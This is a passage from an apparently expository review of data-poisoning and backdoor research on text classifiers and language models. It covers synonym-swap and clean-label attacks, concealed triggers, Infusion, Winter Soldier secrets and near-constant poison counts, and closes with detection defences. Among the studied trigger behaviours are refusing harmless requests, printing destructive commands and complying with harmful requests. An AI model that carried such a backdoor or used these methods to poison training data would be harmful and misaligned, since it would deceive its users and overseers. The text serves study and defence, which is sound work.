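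Word counts must be whole numbers, but gradient steps can make them fractional. One influence-based attack allowed fractional counts during the search and rounded them at random afterwards, so that a count of 0.3 became 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. On 4,137 Enron emails, it raised the error rate from 3% to more than 20%, even though the defender first discarded the 5% of each class that looked most unusual. A version closer to the earlier gradient attacks never raised the error above 10%. The influence-based attack was too slow for IMDB, which has 89,527 word features, but faster methods that don't use influence functions raised the error there from 12% to 29%.

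This is good evidence that influence estimates can guide an attack on a linear text classifier. It is weak evidence that they can guide edits to sentences, since a list of word counts may not match anything a person could write. The added examples also started from wrong labels, which a reader might notice.

### Swapping synonyms in training reviews

Meng and colleagues attacked BERT by replacing words in real training sentences with WordNet synonyms, without changing the labels. The two-stage search selects these swaps by their estimated effect on a saliency score.

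The attack comes in two versions. The first looks for the test word that best supports the correct label and tries to weaken the model's reliance on it. With $s$ for that word's saliency score, the aim is

$$\tilde z = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\;\big(\mathcal{I}_s(\tilde z) - \mathcal{I}_s(z)\big)$$

The second version is meant to make the model rely more on a word that supports a wrong label, so it maximises the same expression, with $s$ now computed for the wrong label.

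In their example, the classifier labels a favourable review of the film *A Thousand Acres* positive with probability 0.782. The reviewer calls two performances the "finest" and the "greatest", but also mentions "negative reviews" and an "underwhelming response". To weaken the words of praise, the attack changes "the perfect witch" to "the flawless witch" in another positive review. To strengthen the misleading words, it changes "negative" to "unfavorable" and "horrible" to "awful" in a negative review of a television comedy. A reader would probably notice nothing odd about these edits.

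Meng and colleagues ran the search for every test example, collected the edits and retrained BERT. They used IMDB and AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, in per cent:

| Edited training examples per test example | IMDB, weaken | IMDB, strengthen | IMDB, both | AG News, weaken | AG News, strengthen | AG News, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
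| 0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | – | 76.8 | 82.0 | – |
| 2 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 63.3 | 71.5 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 35.3 | 18.4 | 36.2 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 30.6 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 3.9 |

Weakening the right word did more damage than strengthening a misleading one at every step. Meng and colleagues suggest that it is easier to draw a model away from the right words than to make it focus on particular wrong ones. Using both kinds of edit was slightly more effective, but they report no repeated runs, so a gap as small as 1.8% against 2.1% may be due to chance.

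### How much of the training set did the edits touch?

Even one edited training example per test example can add up to a large change, because the edits for all the test examples go into the same training set. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews and 25,000 training reviews, so one edit per test review could change every training review. Twenty edits per test review would make 500,000 edits, an average of 20 per training review.

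The number of altered reviews may be far lower. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence functions can return the same few high-loss examples for many different test inputs. If that happened here, a small group of training reviews would have received most of the edits. Meng and colleagues do not report how many distinct examples they changed, or what they did when two test reviews required different changes to the same word.

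The attack can edit a smaller share of the training set on AG News, which has 120,000 training articles and only 7,600 test articles. One edit per test article can change at most 6.3% of the training articles. Accuracy still fell from 94.4% to 76.8%. Random synonym substitutions in that many articles would presumably do almost no harm, so if this figure is right, the choice of edits must matter a great deal.

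Meng and colleagues could have tested that by swapping random words for random synonyms in the same number of training examples, but they report no such control. Its absence matters most for the settings with 10 or 20 edits, where the attack may have rewritten much of the data. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments on refusals, rewriting random examples produced nearly as large a drop as the influence-guided rewrites did.

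### Worse than guessing

The 0.0% accuracy on IMDB is strange. Half of the test reviews are positive, so a classifier that had learned nothing would still get about 50% right. An accuracy that rounds to 0.0% means that the classifier got at most 12 of the 25,000 reviews right, so swapping its two labels would make it almost perfectly accurate.

It is hard to see how synonym swaps could produce this result. The training reviews keep their correct labels and, unless many edits accumulated in each one, most of their original words. A model that fits them ought to do reasonably well on other reviews from the same website. If the edits stopped the model from relying on words of praise, its accuracy should fall towards 50%. To fall well below that, the model would have to treat praise as evidence of a bad review. Edits tailored to a single test review might achieve that for its particular wording,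 but the model uses the same parameters for all 25,000 test reviews and would have to get nearly all of them wrong at once.

Meng and colleagues describe going through all the test examples before retraining. The number would make more sense if they had instead attacked each test review separately, with its own poisoned training set, as Koh and Liang did with photographs. But that would have required 25,000 training runs for each of the 14 attacked IMDB settings in the table, which would take about 40 years in total at an hour per run.

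Work on simpler classifiers suggests how much training text one normally has to change to reverse a prediction. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed to Flip this Prediction?*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) used influence estimates to search for the smallest set of training sentences whose removal would reverse a given prediction. They trained a logistic regression on BERT's representations of 6,920 sentences from film reviews. They found such a set for 79% of the test sentences, with an average of 303 sentences per set, and retraining confirmed the reversal in most cases. A few predictions depended on a single training sentence.

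Relabelling training examples is a more powerful edit than removing them. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that relabelling less than 2% of the training data was often enough to flip a prediction. For film reviews, retraining confirmed about 73% of the predicted reversals. But 2% of 6,920 training sentences is still 138, and swapping in a synonym is a much weaker edit than reversing a label.

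By this standard, it looks implausible that one synonym swap per test review could reduce accuracy on IMDB by a quarter. The comparison is inexact because each test review in the pooled attack is also affected by the edits made for the other 24,999, and a fine-tuned BERT may react more strongly than a logistic regression. Even so, the gap is large enough that the table's results need confirmation before anyone relies on them. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

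### The reversed signs

Meng and colleagues print a rule for weakening a word that takes the maximum and a rule for strengthening a word that takes the minimum. By their own definition of replacement influence, the maximum and minimum should be swapped.

The two stages of the search also conflict. The first selects the training word whose erasure would lower the saliency score most, which is correct for weakening, but the second, as printed, picks the synonym of that word that raises the score most.

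The most likely explanation is a notation error. The word-erasure score subtracts in the opposite order, and all the printed rules would be correct if the program used that order throughout. The published example leaves some doubt, because it replaces "negative" with "unfavorable" in a negative review, which was supposed to make the model rely more on the word "negative". The opposite effect seems more likely, since the edit leaves one fewer case of that word with that label in the training data.

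If the program did follow the printed rules, the edits pushed the saliency scores in the wrong direction and something else caused the fall in accuracy. Running the attack once with each sign would settle this, and a random-synonym control would also help.

### Two different attackers

Koh and Liang and Meng and colleagues both assume an attacker who knows the model and the training data and can edit training examples without touching their labels. The aims are very different:

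| | Koh and Liang | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One test image at a time | Every test example at once |
| What the attacker must know about the test data | The target image and its label | The whole test set and its labels |
| Training examples altered | 1 to 10 of 1,800 | Unreported; possibly all of IMDB |
| Kind of change | Invisible changes to pixels | Visible but natural-looking synonyms |
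| Retraining during the search | After every step | None described for individual edits |

Koh and Liang showed that an attacker with this much knowledge can often reverse a chosen prediction by altering very few images, at least when only the top layer is trained. Retraining confirmed every reversal they counted, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates.

Taken at face value, Meng and colleagues' result shows that someone who can edit a large share of the training text can ruin a classifier without changing a label. Such an attacker is less worrying because the owner would see accuracy collapse on the first ordinary test, and anyone with that much access to the data could do the same damage by cruder means. The table does not show whether an attacker can reverse the prediction for one chosen review by swapping a handful of synonyms in the training text, which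 would be the true counterpart of the experiment with photographs.

The pooled attack is also a harder case for the estimates, because replacement influence predicts the effect of one edit while everything else stays the same, and the attack makes thousands of edits together. Even for convex models, the error bound that Warnecke and colleagues proved is loosest when many edits are made at once.

### Clean-label attacks that do without influence estimates

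*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on one chosen sentence that does not use influence functions. It adapts the idea behind the poisoned dog and fish images to text. Four of the researchers, including Meng, had worked on the synonym attack a year earlier, but the paper does not include that attack among the methods it compares.

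Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a particular negative sentence $x_t$ positive. The search starts from genuine positive training sentences and changes some of their words so that BERT's representation $h$ of the edited sentence $x'$ comes as close as possible to that of the target:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert h(x') - h(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The edited sentence must stay fluent and keep roughly its original meaning, so that "positive" remains the right label. Training on such sentences makes the classifier more likely to label text near the target "positive". In one case the search changed "romantic comedy genre" to "romantic sitcom category" and "Seattle" to "Vancouver", among several other edits. The reported distance score, which may be a squared distance, fell from 284.5 to 17.8, while the closest genuine training sentence scored 19.7.

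Gan and colleagues ran the attack 300 times on SST-2 with the smaller BERT, and it succeeded in 98.0% of runs. It required adding about 40 sentences, or 0.6% of the training set. The success rate on AG News was 92.8%. Human judges agreed with the labels of all the poisoned SST-2 sentences they checked. Accuracy on other SST-2 sentences fell from 92.3% to 89.7%, which a careful owner of the classifier might notice.

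Gan and colleagues froze the language model while training on the poisoned data, so the representations they had matched could not change. These figures might not hold if the victim fine-tuned every layer, because training could move the representations of the poisoned sentences back towards those of the other positive sentences, as happened with the images.

Most other clean-label attacks on text use a trigger phrase or some other recognisable pattern. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes a kind in which the trigger is a style of writing. The poisoned training texts have that style and correct labels, and the trained classifier gives the label the attacker wants to any text in the same style. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes clean-label attacks on text as underexplored and harder than attacks with false labels.

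Clean-label attacks are harder because of the factor $q$. If a review is plainly positive, the model already fits its label, so learning that the trigger means "positive" would improve the fit very little. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, therefore put the trigger in the examples where a substitute model gave the correct label the lowest probability. They poisoned 2% of the training data and tested 48 combinations of classifier, dataset and trigger. Choosing examples this way instead of at random raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7%. For BERT on IMDB with an inserted sentence as the trigger, the rate rose from 10% to 62%.

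Part of the average gain may come from training runs that failed. In six of the 48 combinations, random selection had a success rate of zero while accuracy on ordinary text was 49.9% or 86.0%, which suggests that the classifier gave almost everything the same label. Without those six, the averages are 48% and 68%, still a considerable improvement. The selection requires only the substitute model's predicted probabilities, so an attacker can exploit ambiguous examples without computing influence estimates.

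## Do such attacks work on unseen victims and on language models?

Koh and Liang computed their edits on the model they were attacking. A real attacker usually can't, because the victim's parameters don't exist until the victim has trained on the poisoned data. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, designed an attack for this situation. The attacker adds a few labelled sentences to the training data, and the trained classifier labels sentences containing a trigger phrase, such as a film title, as positive. The added sentences contain no part of the trigger, so a victim who searches the training data for the phrase won't find them.

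### Two nested problems

Let $D$ be the clean training data and $P$ the added examples. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the average loss on a set of sentences that contain the trigger, computed with the label the attacker wants. The attacker's aim is

$$\min_P\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D\cup P,\,\theta)$$

The inner minimisation is the victim's training, and the outer one is the attacker's choice of text. Solving this directly would take a training run for every candidate text, so Wallace and colleagues replace the run with a single step of gradient descent:

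$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D\cup P,\,\theta_t)$$

They then differentiate $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{t+1})$ with respect to the added text. A gradient taken through actual training steps in this way is called an unrolled gradient. If $x$ is the input of one added example, the step averages over $n$ examples, and $M$ is the mixed derivative at $\theta_t$, the chain rule gives

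$$\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{t+1}) = -\frac{\eta}{n}\,M^\top\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

Perturbation influence has the same form, with $H^{-1}$ in place of the step size $\eta$. The unrolled gradient therefore needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum. But it covers only one step and leaves out how the change would affect later steps.

The two quantities are closely related. At a minimum, unrolling $T$ steps on the full dataset would replace $\eta$ with

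$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^k$$

which approaches $H^{-1}$ as $T$ grows, provided that $H$ has an inverse and $\eta$ is small enough. Perturbation influence is what one would get by unrolling forever, and Wallace and colleagues keep only the first term.

For words, the one-step gradient has the same weakness as perturbation influence. In the two-word model, it predicts that deleting "good" from the third review raises the test score by $\eta/3$, although retraining lowers it. Deleting the word and then taking the step lowers the score by $\eta/9$, which at least has the right sign. Wallace and colleagues include a similar check. They use the gradient only to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, then recompute the step with each token in place and keep the token that gives the lowest $L_{\text{adv}}$.

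The attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters, so the attack averages the gradient over several clean models, trained with different random seeds and stopped at different points. It also averages over random batches, since the attacker can't know which examples will share a batch with the poison. A word that helps the attack for only one set of parameters should score badly on average.

### Results for film reviews, chat and translation

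The victim was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned on 67,439 training examples from film reviews. Most are fragments of about 6,900 full sentences. To test a trigger, Wallace and colleagues took 100 negative sentences and replaced the main noun phrase with the trigger, as in "James Bond: No Time to Die is boring". They trained each victim with a new random seed.

Adding 50 training examples that never mentioned James Bond made the classifier label 49% of these negative sentences as positive. When the 50 examples did contain the trigger, the figure was 100%, as it was for the two other triggers tested, "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor". Accuracy on ordinary validation sentences fell from 94.8% to no lower than 94.7%.

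Leaving out the trigger thus roughly halved the number of successes for James Bond. The added examples also still looked suspicious. One, labelled "positive", reads "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time". A reader would notice both the broken English and the wrong label. The attack is hard to find by searching for the trigger, but it is not a clean-label attack in the sense that a reader would accept the labels. Wallace and colleagues also tested some defences, but these had to inspect much of the data to find many of the added examples.

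It isn't entirely clear why the hidden version works. The clean-label attack by Gan and colleagues relied on making the network represent the poison and the target alike. Wallace and colleagues checked whether this explained their attack too. In a clean model, the representations of many of their poison examples were further from those of the James Bond sentences than ordinary training examples were, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

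The researchers also attacked two systems that generate text. In the first attack, they tried to make a small language model, fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments, produce negative remarks after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 added examples that did not contain those words, people judged nearly 20% of the model's continuations negative. In the second, they tried to make a German-to-English translation system turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". With more than 30 examples containing the trigger, the success rate was 100%. When the examples left out the trigger but could still contain the word "coffee", the rate passed 40% only at about 150 examples, some of them repeats.

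The victims in these experiments were unseen only in that they had new random seeds. They shared the architecture of the attacker's models, and the attacker also needs some knowledge of the clean training data. Wallace and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker can often guess the architecture, but they did not test transfer to a different one.

### Editing documents that are already there

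Rosser and colleagues use influence estimates instead. Their method, Infusion, edits a small number of existing training examples and adds none. The attacker has a substitute model and a representative sample of the training data, and chooses a quantity $f$ to increase, such as the probability of a wrong label. EK-FAC gives the vector $u$, the damped inverse curvature times the gradient of $f$. The attacker uses $u$ to rank the training examples by influence and to compute how each should change, then edits the selected examples in small steps along their perturbation influence, up to a fixed limit. Rosser and colleagues then return to a late checkpoint and repeat the rest of the training on the edited data.

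They edit the 100 examples with the most negative influence on the loss for the attacker's target. They say that giving these examples less weight would lower that loss, but according to their printed formula it would raise it. Their explanation would be right if their software reports influence with the opposite sign. The choice seems good in practice, since it worked better in their comparison than choosing random examples, the most positive ones, those with the largest influence of either sign, or the last ones in training order.

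Rosser and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small image network on 45,000 of the photographs for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then altered 100 of these, or 0.2%, by amounts too small to see, and repeated only the last epoch of training. They did this for 200 test images with each of the ten classes as the target, making 2,000 runs. The attack raised the target's probability in every run, by an average of 23 percentage points. The target was the top prediction in 37% of runs, up from 10% before the attack.

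The starting figure of 10% follows from the design, because one of the ten targets for each image was the class that the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 runs, the attack made the target the top prediction 547 times, or 30%. That is the fairer measure of how often it changed a prediction. (The paper also reports that the true class lost probability in all 2,000 runs, which can't be right for the 200 in which the true class was the target.)

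Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Infusion also did much better than replacing one training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image. Replacing all 100 images with such copies usually worked better than Infusion. An attacker who can write false labels therefore has little reason to use Infusion. Its advantage is that the labels stay correct and the test image appears nowhere in the training data.

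Transfer to another architecture was weak. Rosser and colleagues computed edits on each of two kinds of image network and tested them on the other, using three test images for each pair of true and target class. The target class's probability rose by 0.2 to 0.5 for some pairs but hardly changed for many. Edits computed on the simpler network transferred better than those computed on the other. These figures somewhat overstate transfer, because each pair's figure is the best of its three images.

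### Why longer training weakens the effect

When Rosser and colleagues restarted training from earlier checkpoints, the effect generally shrank, and it was weakest when they trained the network from scratch. They suggest that longer training gives the model more opportunity to recover from the edits.

When a network trains from scratch, the edits probably stop pushing its parameters in the intended direction. If they kept doing so, the effect should grow, because the network sees the edited images ten times instead of once. Infusion computes the edits from one snapshot of the parameters near the end of training. A network that starts again passes through quite different parameters, where the same change to an image produces a different gradient. The estimates that Schioppa and colleagues tested on BERT likewise held for only a few steps.

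Training for one more epoch from a late checkpoint also suits the estimate particularly well. Bae and colleagues showed that influence describes how a trained model adjusts to a change while its other predictions stay roughly the same. Averaging over models from different stages of training, as Wallace and colleagues do, might make Infusion's edits last longer, but nobody appears to have tried this.

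### Ciphers and confident models

Rosser and colleagues next attacked a small language model that had learned the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The prompt gives the shift and the plain text, and the model writes the encrypted text. They tried to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. They changed 100 of 30,000 training examples (0.33%, though the paper reports 0.03%) by altering the embeddings directly, which no real attacker could do by editing text.

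In one run with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attack was designed to promote a shift of 9. That shift gained more than any other wrong shift. Its log-probability relative to the correct answer rose by 2.24, so the ratio of the two probabilities grew about ninefold. The model still gave the correct answer with high probability. If a wrong answer starts out 10,000 times less likely than the right one, a ninefold gain leaves it about 1,000 times less likely.

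The model's confidence also makes edits to the training data less effective. Ambiguous examples are the best ones to edit, as with Koh and Liang's photographs, and few examples are ambiguous to a model that has learned a simple rule such as the Caesar cipher well.

With 26 letters, the attack had somewhat more success with shifts that share a factor with 26. With 29 letters, no such shifts exist because 29 is prime, and the attack had less success throughout. Rosser and colleagues link this to the circular patterns that networks often use to represent this kind of arithmetic, and conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies tendencies a model already has. The evidence is suggestive, with a correlation between the model's original loss on a shift and the change in that loss of 0.36 for 26 letters and 0.65 for 29.

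### A small language model

The last experiment comes closest to editing real text. Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with 8 million parameters on 2.1 million simple children's stories. They tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" for "bee". In that example, they defined $f$ as the difference between the log-probabilities of "cat" and "bee", summed over the places where "bee" was the correct next word.

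The researchers used gradients to edit words in 100 stories. They gave each position in a story a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, with all the weight initially on the original word. They adjusted the weights through gradient steps, then chose the word with the largest weight at each position. This changed about 19 tokens per story, roughly a tenth of the text. They then reran the model's last 1,000 training steps, which covered 64,000 stories.

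In 90 runs with different pairs of animals, $f$ rose in most cases, and the target animal gained significantly more probability than the eight animals not involved. But on average, the target became more likely than the original animal at only 0.1% of the positions, so the edits almost never changed what the model would write.

In one published example, to promote "cat" over "bee", the method removed "cat" from a story and inserted "bee" and "hive", the reverse of what a person would try. This may make sense in a language model, where each word is both something to predict and context for later words. Putting "bee" in front of a remaining "cat" could teach the model to connect the two. The estimate could also have been wrong about words, as perturbation influence is in the two-word model. Retraining with only that story edited would probably change the model too little to show which explanation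 is right.

The story experiments were harder than the photograph experiments in four ways: the model was larger, the edits were a smaller share of the data, EK-FAC was less accurate, and words can't change gradually. The experiments do not show how much each difference mattered. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that their current attacks would still work after full pretraining or the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Luo and colleagues got sizeable changes in much larger models, but they did so by rewriting whole responses in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data.

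### Hidden poison that survives training from scratch

A different gradient method has worked through a full training run. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a language model on their data. They made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears as such in the training data. They maximised cosine similarity to find texts whose gradient points in the same direction as the secret's, so that a training step on such a text moves the parameters much as a step on the secret would.

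They then trained new models from scratch, with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 5 to 10 billion tokens of text, of which the poison made up less than 0.005%. To test transfer between model sizes, they used four secrets with one-token responses and counted a secret as learned if the response was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The p-values they report correspond to a 135-million-parameter victim learning one of the four secrets when the poison came from a model of the same size, two when it came from a 360-million-parameter model, and three when it came from the largest model. These results are extremely unlikely to be due to chance, since the vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. But getting one token into the top ten is a much weaker effect than controlling what a model writes.

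The secret prompts were 256 random tokens, so the clean data contained no competing response for the model to learn. The poison was also gibberish, and a standard quality filter flagged all of it. Inserting the secret directly into the training data worked even better than the poison.

### Plain insertion

That is also the main lesson of the largest poisoning experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random tokens. They wrote these documents without using gradients. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed.

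The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016%. They trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, but poisoning them took no more documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

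This need not contradict the influence formula, in which the effect of one example is scaled by $1/n$. Suppose a linear model is trained on reviews, and a word occurs in only one of them. Ordinary least squares gives that word whatever weight makes the review fit exactly, however many other reviews there are. More clean data shrink the factor $1/n$, but they also shrink the curvature of the average loss along that word's weight, and the two effects cancel. A trigger that never occurs in clean text is similar to such a word. However, a network is not a linear model, and Souly and colleagues point to another likely factor, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

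The same reasoning may explain why the concealed attacks are so much weaker. The 50 sentences that never mention James Bond consist of words that also occur in ordinary reviews, and training on those reviews pulls the words' weights back. Similarly, every ordinary story about bees counteracts an edit that promotes "cat" over "bee".

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and more complex ones may take more documents. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text after a related attack, the effect slowly weakened. They did not test whether it survives the safety training that follows pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to similar attacks depends on model size and how far training has progressed, so the number of documents needed may be less constant under other training schedules.

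### Does influence help to choose what to poison?

Influence estimates could help even an attacker who writes explicit poison decide where to put it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tried this on three models that summarise several documents at once. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples, ranked the examples by an influence estimate that takes little compute, and replaced the summaries of the most influential ones with versions that reversed the sentiment or added toxic remarks. They left the documents unchanged.

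Poisoning 5% of the data with reversed summaries had a slight effect, while poisoning 30% strongly skewed all three models. The chosen examples also worked on models other than the one used to choose them. For example, when examples chosen with a model called BART were used to poison 10% of the data for another model, T5, it reversed 23% of its summaries. With 20% poisoned, it reversed 80%. The models also began copying sentences from the documents instead of paraphrasing them.

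If a fifth of the training summaries are reversed, a model that merely imitated its training data would reverse about a fifth of its own summaries, so 80% is surprisingly high. Careful selection of the reversed examples might explain this, but the main results include no runs with randomly chosen examples for comparison. An attacker who controls a fifth of the data also has little need for a sophisticated method.

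Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, ran the missing comparison on a different task. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 or 200 clean examples plus two to five poisoned ones, which paired a trigger with one of three unwanted behaviours: refusing harmless requests, printing a destructive command, or agreeing to harmful requests. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only which ones they used. Their method fine-tunes the model on several hundred sets of examples, trains a small network to predict from the text how well a set will work, and then tests the most promising sets.

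The table gives the success rate of the best set each method found in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The influence method is the strongest of those tried, and it also uses the similarity of internal representations.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned predictor | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

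On average, choosing sets by influence worked no better than trying random ones, but it helped somewhat when the attacker could do only a few runs. The best of ten sets ranked by influence averaged 40%, compared with 24% for a typical random set, although part of that gap comes from picking the best of ten.

One reason is that influence methods score examples one at a time, and adding up these scores, however accurate, cannot capture how poisoned examples work together. On the refusal task, Muhamed and colleagues built a set of poisoned examples by repeatedly adding whichever one helped most in actual fine-tuning. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no effect.

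They also used influence scores to edit poisoned text, which is the nearest thing to a direct test of word edits in a language model. Starting from a set that the influence method had chosen, they swapped tokens in one example whenever a swap raised its influence score. These swaps could roughly double the score. Success rose from 38% to 69% on the refusal task but stayed between 9% and 13% on the other two tasks, so a higher score did not always mean a stronger attack.

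Their results also do not fully fit the claim that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, however much clean data there is. When they doubled the clean data and kept the same few poisoned examples, the success rate fell to zero if each training step used the full dataset. With ordinary small batches, it still reached 71% for some random seeds. Presumably a handful of poisoned examples is so close to the minimum needed that small changes in training decide whether the attack succeeds.

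### A Wikipedia editing campaign

Advocates also edit text that language models train on. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. Their edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, so they are advocacy rather than an attack. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) traced the effect of 125 of these edits on language models. The researchers disclose that they work with animal welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the editing group.

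They first used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rank 72 sections of Wikipedia articles by how similar their gradients were to those of various questions. Half the sections came from the campaign, and half covered other matters in the same articles. The campaign's sections filled 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions about the same companies and people. The method can therefore match a text to its topic, but a keyword search could probably do that too.

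The second test used MAGIC, a method that carries the unrolled gradient through every step of a training run instead of one. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 sections from the campaign and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. With each of five random seeds, the ten most influential texts for animal welfare questions all came from the campaign. For the other questions, four to six of the ten did, as expected by chance. To check the estimates, they left out each of five groups of texts in turn, and the estimates ranked the groups' effects perfectly in all ten runs. A perfect ranking of five groups has a 1 in 120 chance of occurring at random, so ten out of ten strongly supports full unrolling, at least in a very short training run.

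They also fine-tuned one model on the campaign's sections and another on the unrelated passages. The first had 32% lower perplexity on animal welfare text, so it predicted that text better. According to the abstract, the text was held out from training, but the description of the method suggests that it was the same 118 sections the model had trained on. If so, some of the gain could be memorisation. And because the comparison passages were about other subjects, any text on animal welfare might have had the same effect.

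Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already shaped the leading chatbots, because those models also train on Wikipedia. They estimate that the larger training data dilute the effect only two- to fivefold, but they calculate this as if the edits in their experiment had been part of a trillion tokens of pretraining text. They measured the effect in fine-tuning runs where the edits made up half of 236 passages, so the real dilution must be far greater. They did not measure how any model answers questions about a restaurant's chickens.

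## Can influence estimates expose poisoned training text and altered inputs?

The owner of a poisoned classifier can compute influence using the actual model and training data, whereas an attacker often must use substitutes. The owner's task is also easier than predicting the effect of an edit, because a ranking that puts most of the poisoned examples near the top is useful even if the estimated effects are the wrong size. The owner can read those examples, or delete them and retrain. Influence estimates might also help detect text that was altered before being submitted to an unpoisoned classifier, if the prediction for that text depends on unusual training examples.

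### Searching without influence estimates

Wallace and colleagues tried three defences against their own concealed attack on a film-review classifier. None uses influence estimates, so they provide a baseline for defences that do.

The simplest defence is to stop training early. In a version of the attack whose added sentences contained the James Bond trigger, the success rate rose gradually during training, while accuracy on ordinary sentences rose much faster and then levelled off. Stopping sooner than usual therefore weakens the attack, though it also sacrifices some accuracy. But an owner who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success rate, and so has no way to decide when to stop.

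The other two defences rank the training examples for a person to inspect. The training set had 6,970 examples, excluding sentence fragments, and 50 of them were poisoned. Many of the concealed examples were broken English, so the researchers first ranked all the examples by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts a text, from highest to lowest. The top 622 (9% of the data) included only 18 of the 50, compared with four or five in a random sample of that size. Many genuine review sentences are also hard to predict, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites".

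The third defence requires the owner to have already found some misclassified inputs containing the trigger. It ranks training examples by how close their internal representations are to the nearest of those inputs. Inspecting the top 1,555 examples, or 22% of the data, uncovered 42 of the 50 poisoned examples. Wallace and colleagues conclude that about half of the poison is easy to find, but that finding 90% means inspecting much of the training set. Deleting these 1,555 examples without inspecting them would also discard 1,513 genuine ones.

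### Why successful poison can get a low score

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that poisoned examples tend to get lower influence scores the better the model has learned them. Examples that the model fits confidently have small gradients, and an attack succeeds when the model has learned to fit its poison. Searching for high influence scores can therefore miss the poison, even when the attacker can add only a few examples and each must have a large effect on the targeted predictions.

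They showed this with a network trained to classify images as frogs or aeroplanes. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 other training images. If the network classifies a new zero as an aeroplane, the 150 zeros are the obvious explanation. Yet the existing estimators, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently failed to rank them as highly influential.

The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives a score proportional to

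$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)\rVert}$$

which is a weighted sum of cosine similarities. These give only a ranking, but a search for poison needs nothing more.

The owner doesn't have to know which inputs the attacker targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the scores for every input the owner is worried about, flag the inputs that have an unusual number of highly influential training examples, and then delete those training examples. They tested the method on text, images and speech, and in the best cases it found all the poison without flagging any clean examples.

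### The influence graph

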